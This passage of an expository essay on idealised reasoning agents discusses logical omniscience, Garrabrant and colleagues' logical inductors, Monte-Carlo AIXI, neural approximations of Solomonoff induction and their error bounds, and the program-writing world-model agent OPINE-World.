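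Counterfactual mugging is therefore an objection only to updating first and then choosing by the posterior alone. Even if Altair left the learning process unspecified, he would still have to decide whether his ideal agent pays, because two agents with the same prior and evidence can answer differently. But if he chose the updateless answer, he would have to describe the agent by its original prior as well as its current world model, because it uses that prior to choose.

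## Learners with limited time and memory

An agent inside its world has limited time to think and limited memory for hypotheses. It may know a rule without having worked out what follows from it, and Bayesian updating does not account for this.

### A digit of pi

Suppose the council announces that it will open the north bridge if the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, and the south bridge if it is odd. The courier knows what π is, but she has no computer and only a few minutes to decide. Giving each bridge a 50% chance would be sensible.

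Probability theory doesn't allow the courier to be uncertain whether the digit is even. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is even, that follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so every claim implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". She must then be as sure that the digit is even as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is odd, she must be just as sure of that. A Bayesian agent can never be uncertain about anything that logic settles, a requirement that philosophers call logical omniscience. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free information, had recognised the problem by 1950.

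Updating requires the same omniscience, since an agent can't apply Bayes' rule until it has worked out what its hypotheses predict. The rule also covers only changes of opinion caused by observations. If the courier spends an hour calculating the digit by hand, her opinion should change even though she has observed nothing new about the world.

The Dutch book argument doesn't help either. Suppose a bookmaker has already calculated the 87,653rd digit of π. If he knows it is even, he can sell the courier a £1 ticket that pays £2 if it is odd. She considers the price fair, but she is certain to lose £1. By that standard, she is irrational for not knowing the digit.

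### Prices on sentences

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a weaker standard, under which a reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by bookmakers whose strategies are quick to compute. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process, such as a community of mathematicians, publishes more and more theorems.

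A trader is a program that places orders each day, based on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Its holdings have a value for each way the sentences could be true or false, given the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit.

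For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. By day 1,010 it is $505 ahead, and its profit keeps growing, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose it buys ten shares in one such sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. If the mathematicians then prove that at least one of the two sentences is true, the trader's shares are worth at least $10. The criterion therefore penalizes prices that are inconsistent with each other, as well as prices that are too low on theorems.

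### Two theorems about logical inductors

The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents per cycle and never risk more than 40 cents, so it would exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues use similar traders to show that the final prices obey the laws of probability and that every theorem's final price is $1.

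The second result, provability induction, shows that a logical inductor can do better than waiting for proofs, which would also produce the right prices for theorems eventually. For any list of theorems whose statements are quick to write down, the price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches $1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are.

For example, suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input and takes twice as long on each input as on the one before. Nobody can prove in general that it never outputs anything else. Confirming this for input 100 by running the program would take about 10³⁰ times as long as for input 1. But a logical inductor eventually learns the pattern, and from then on it is nearly certain of each new case long before anyone can check it. If it weren't, a trader could wait until a share in the new case cost less than, say, 95 cents, buy one, hold it until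 the proof appeared, and then repeat. The trader would never risk more than $1 and would make at least 5 cents each time.

Logical inductors also handle the courier's problem sensibly. If no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

The theorem sets no limit on how long the learning takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the known limits are poor. A logical inductor could have absurd prices for the first billion days. They also show that no computable reasoner can have every desirable property. For example, none can both end up with logically consistent beliefs and approach certainty in every true general law as it checks more and more of the law's cases.

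### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can produce a logical inductor for any deductive process. In outline, their algorithm does the following each day.

1. It takes the next trader from a list of all efficiently computable traders and adds it to those it is already considering.
2. It combines their orders into those of a single large trader, limiting how much each can lose.
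3. It looks for prices at which the large trader has almost nothing to gain by trading, and posts them.

Suitable prices exist because a trader's orders can't jump when a price changes slightly. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, no price would stop it from trading. If its orders have to change gradually, there is a price in between at which it doesn't trade. The same condition lets a logical inductor learn accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, so it avoids a paradox like that of the road map that the builders read.

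The algorithm is far too slow to use. Even for 20 sentences priced to the nearest cent, there are about 10⁴⁰ combinations of prices to consider, and the number of sentences and traders keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method theoretically interesting but impractical. A stricter limit on the traders' computing time would give a faster reasoner that learns fewer patterns, so there is a different ideal for each limit.

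A logical inductor also doesn't choose what to think about. It may spend a day on the twin prime conjecture when the courier needs to know about a single digit of π. Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later defined a counterpart for decisions, the bounded rational inductive agent. For each decision, hypotheses recommend options and predict their rewards. Roughly, the agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. This seems a good standard when the agent can recover from its mistakes. If one test could ruin the agent permanently, the standard faces the same objection as the versions of AIXI that explore every trap.

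### Whether an unreachable ideal is any use

A logical inductor can outdo every efficient trader because it is allowed more computing time than any of them. Solomonoff's predictor, which considers every computable hypothesis, can outdo every computable predictor because it is not computable itself. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose sceptical comment on *Embedded World-Models* was discussed in the previous section, thinks ideals that rely on such an advantage are nearly useless as guides.

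On this view, describing a good practical method as an approximation of the ideal is misleading. A strong chess player will often choose the same moves as someone who consults every possible player and weights their advice by past results. But the strong player doesn't consult anyone, so this procedure doesn't explain why she plays well.

Defenders of uncomputable ideals reply that an engineer can start with such an ideal and add simplifying assumptions until a computer can run the result. One defender gives the example of estimating how a depth camera is moving. The exact problem is very hard, but a method that needs little computation works if the differences between two pictures come mainly from simple shifts and rotations. When the method fails, the engineer can check the assumptions to find the cause.

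Nostalgebraist answers by comparing approximations of an ideal to the many infinite series that add up to π. The first five terms of 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + … give 3.340, while the first five terms of another standard series, 3 + 4/(2·3·4) − 4/(4·5·6) + …, give 3.140. Both series sum to exactly π, but after five terms the first one's error is about a hundred times larger, so we have to study the series themselves to choose between them.

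Whether an uncomputable ideal can still lead engineers to good methods is partly a question for experiments.

### A version of AIXI that runs

In 2009 Joel Veness and others built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) treats AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour when computation is unlimited, and replaces each of its two halves with a method that needs less computation.

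For learning, "A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the mixture over all programs with context-tree weighting. A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few, and how far back it looks can depend on what those bits are. For instance, it might use only the last bit if that was a 1, but the last three if it was a 0. There are 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits. Context-tree weighting calculates the exact Bayesian average over all of them, with more weight on simpler trees, by updating only six sets of counts for each new bit.

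The other half of AIXI is planning. Exact planning considers every possible future, and with four actions and ten possible observations per step, there are about 10¹⁶ futures of ten steps each. The agent built by Veness and colleagues instead samples futures from its model and concentrates on those that look promising. They reported encouraging results on a range of problems that involved chance and hidden information.

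Veness and colleagues prove that, for any tree in the mixture, the total squared error in the agent's predictions is at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the tree's prior weight, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment and that tree. If some tree describes the environment exactly, the second term is zero. If none comes close, the second term can keep growing, and the agent may never predict well. The agent's design comes from AIXI, but the agent's success on a particular problem depends on whether context trees suit that problem, much as nostalgebraist's argument would suggest.

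### Networks trained on random programs

*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) uses neural networks to approximate a much wider mixture. If each training sequence comes from a randomly chosen program, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture of those programs, weighted by how often each is chosen. A large enough network with enough training should therefore learn to predict as the mixture does. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it learns about a new sequence only while reading it.

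Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions and used their output as training data. Each program could run for 1,000 steps, use 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols. They also used two simpler sources of data, random context trees and a set of 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They trained five kinds of network in three sizes, each for 500,000 training steps, with 128 sequences per step.

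Context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor for the data from context trees, and the largest transformer and one other large network matched it almost exactly. This is good evidence that a network can learn to predict like a Bayesian mixture without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

Nobody can calculate the best possible result for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. They based this limit on a shortened version of the program that had printed each sequence. All the networks had a loss below the limit, and larger networks did better.

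The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the limit is calculated from one known program and leaves out all the others that print the same sequence. Suppose the known program has a weight of one in 1,000, but all the programs that print the sequence have a combined weight of one in ten. The limit on the loss is then 6.9, while the ideal predictor's loss is 2.3. A network with a loss of 5 would be below the limit, but its loss would still be about twice the ideal predictor's.

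The networks also showed little of the generality that makes Solomonoff's predictor attractive. Training on random programs only slightly improved transformers' performance on the 15 tasks. Solomonoff's guarantee covers sequences of any length, but transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. One older type of network did better on these.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggested that large language models' ability to learn from examples in their input could be seen as a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that low prediction loss doesn't show that a network weights programs by their length. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) approaches the same ideal through compression. It describes a neural network meant to approximate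 the best possible method of compressing data, which is also the best possible predictor.

### How a good average can hide large errors

Any trained network will fall slightly short of the exact mixture. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) finds that almost all of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds on average over all environments, weighted by the prior, though very little of it may hold in a single rare environment.

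A network's expected loss can be only about 0.01 bits per sequence above that of the exact mixture even if the network predicts badly in a rare environment. Suppose one environment has a prior weight of one in a million and always produces the same sequence, whose opening almost never occurs otherwise. The network could match the mixture everywhere else but, after seeing that opening, assign probability one half to each of the next 10,000 bits. This adds at most 10,000 bits of loss about once in a million sequences, or about 0.01 bits on average. On that same sequence, the exact mixture would give the true bit a probability of one half or less at most 19 times.

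Li and Teng prove that the extra error can be this large for infinitely many environments. If η is the network's average excess loss in bits and *K* is the environment's complexity, the extra error can grow in proportion to η·2^*K*, doubling with each extra bit of complexity. But the total extra squared error, averaged over environments using the prior, is at most 0.7η, or 0.007 in the example. They used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, then checked and revised them.

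The remedy is to choose training data for the tasks one cares about, which requires knowing in advance what they are. If a designer draws a tenth of the training sequences from a rare family of environments, the part of the guarantee that comes from the network's imperfection is proportional to η/0.1 for that family, however rare it was before.

The choice of universal machine also matters more for a network than for the exact mixture. If each of two machines can simulate the other with a ten-bit prefix, Li and Teng's guarantee allows a network trained with one to have up to about a million times as much approximation error when measured against the other.

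### When an agent plans with an imperfect model

The problem can be worse for an agent, because its own choices determine which predictions matter. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) extended Li and Teng's results to agents that plan with an approximate mixture. Suppose the courier's model comes from records of 10,000 trips, only ten of them on the south road. The model could fit these records almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the south road. If its estimates for the south road are too optimistic, a planner will choose that road because of the mistake.

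Suwandi measures this risk by comparing how often a situation arises under the new plan with how often it arose in training. If the courier now always goes south, each situation on the south road is 1,000 times as common as it was, and the guarantee allows 1,000 times as much error. This factor can multiply the penalty for a rare environment, but only if the agent can tell which environment it is in from what it sees before making a prediction.

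If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the error in a plan's predicted value is at most

$$\delta+\sqrt{\frac{c\,\eta\ln 2}{2}}$$

Here δ is the chance that the plan leads to a situation more than *c* times as common under the plan as in training. If δ is 5%, *c* is 10 and the excess training loss η is 0.0001 bits, the error is at most about 0.07. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped. More training on the same kind of trips reduces the second term but can leave the first unchanged.

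The simulation lemma avoided this problem by assuming that the model was accurate in every state. Suwandi's result shows that a theorist could replace this assumption when the model comes from data, but the new assumption would have to include where the data came from, or at least which situations they covered.

### A world model written as a program

Some recent systems learn a model by writing a program and correcting it. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) tests one such system on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games that come without instructions. The system sees only the screen and its rewards, and has to discover what the objects are, how its actions affect them and what the goal is. In one game, clicking a square changes its colour, and the player has to make every square match a nearby clue.

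OPINE-World uses Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write a Python program that predicts the result of each action. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It acts and adds the result to a record of everything it has seen.
2. It checks whether the program predicts the whole record correctly. If not, the language model rewrites the program.
3. Once the program fits the record, a planner uses it to search for actions that lead to a reward. If the plan fails, the failure shows where the program is wrong.
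4. If there is no promising plan, the system tries actions whose effects it is least sure of.

To measure uncertainty, OPINE-World counts the effects of each action on each type of object. Suppose a click either changes a square's colour or does nothing. After one click that changes the colour, the system estimates a probability of 2/3 that the next click will too. After ten such clicks, the estimate is 11/12. If five clicks change the colour and five do nothing, the estimate is 1/2, and more clicks of the same kind won't make the outcome easier to predict. The games are deterministic, so a mixed record means the model has missed some difference between the squares, and the system looks for it.

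OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4% on a measure that compares its number of actions with a person's. The same language model scored 1.5% on its own. Without the Bayesian counts, the system completed 12 games and scored 58.2%, mostly because it repeated familiar actions and never found some essential rule. The results cover only games without chance. Courtis and colleagues also warn that a program can fit the whole record and still be wrong about objects the system has never touched.

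This agent has a separate world model that a planner consults, which is the structure Wentworth hopes to find in agents generally. But its designers built that structure in, so its success doesn't show that good behaviour requires it.

Courtis and colleagues also gave several versions of the system the same record of play but made them organise their programs differently. The versions differed in how accurately they predicted new situations and in how much they had to rewrite when a rule of the game changed. The quality of a model therefore depended on how the system built it as well as on the past data.

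### What a theorist can assume about a limited agent

One could defend Altair's proposal by pointing out that all these differences are in the finished model, so a theorist could still describe the model and leave out how the agent got it.

But the theorist also has to decide which models an agent could have, and this depends on learning. Altair's caveat that models must be learnable rules out Solomonoff's exact mixture. It also casts doubt on the assumption that a model is equally accurate everywhere, since training to a small average error can leave large errors in rare environments and after rarely tried actions. The recovery theorems imply that such limits on an agent's model also limit what it can do.

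Limited thinking time causes a different problem, because knowing an agent's model may not be enough to tell what it will predict. Suppose two couriers have the same evidence, the same accurate map and the same 20 parcels to deliver. The stops can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. If one courier has a minute to choose an order and the other has an hour, they may disagree about whether they can finish by noon. A theory of such agents has to include how much they have worked out and how their opinions will change as they think further.

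Altair could count this thinking as part of planning, which he does want to describe. That seems reasonable for searching through routes, but less convincing for a logical inductor, which uses earlier theorems to learn which new conjectures to trust.
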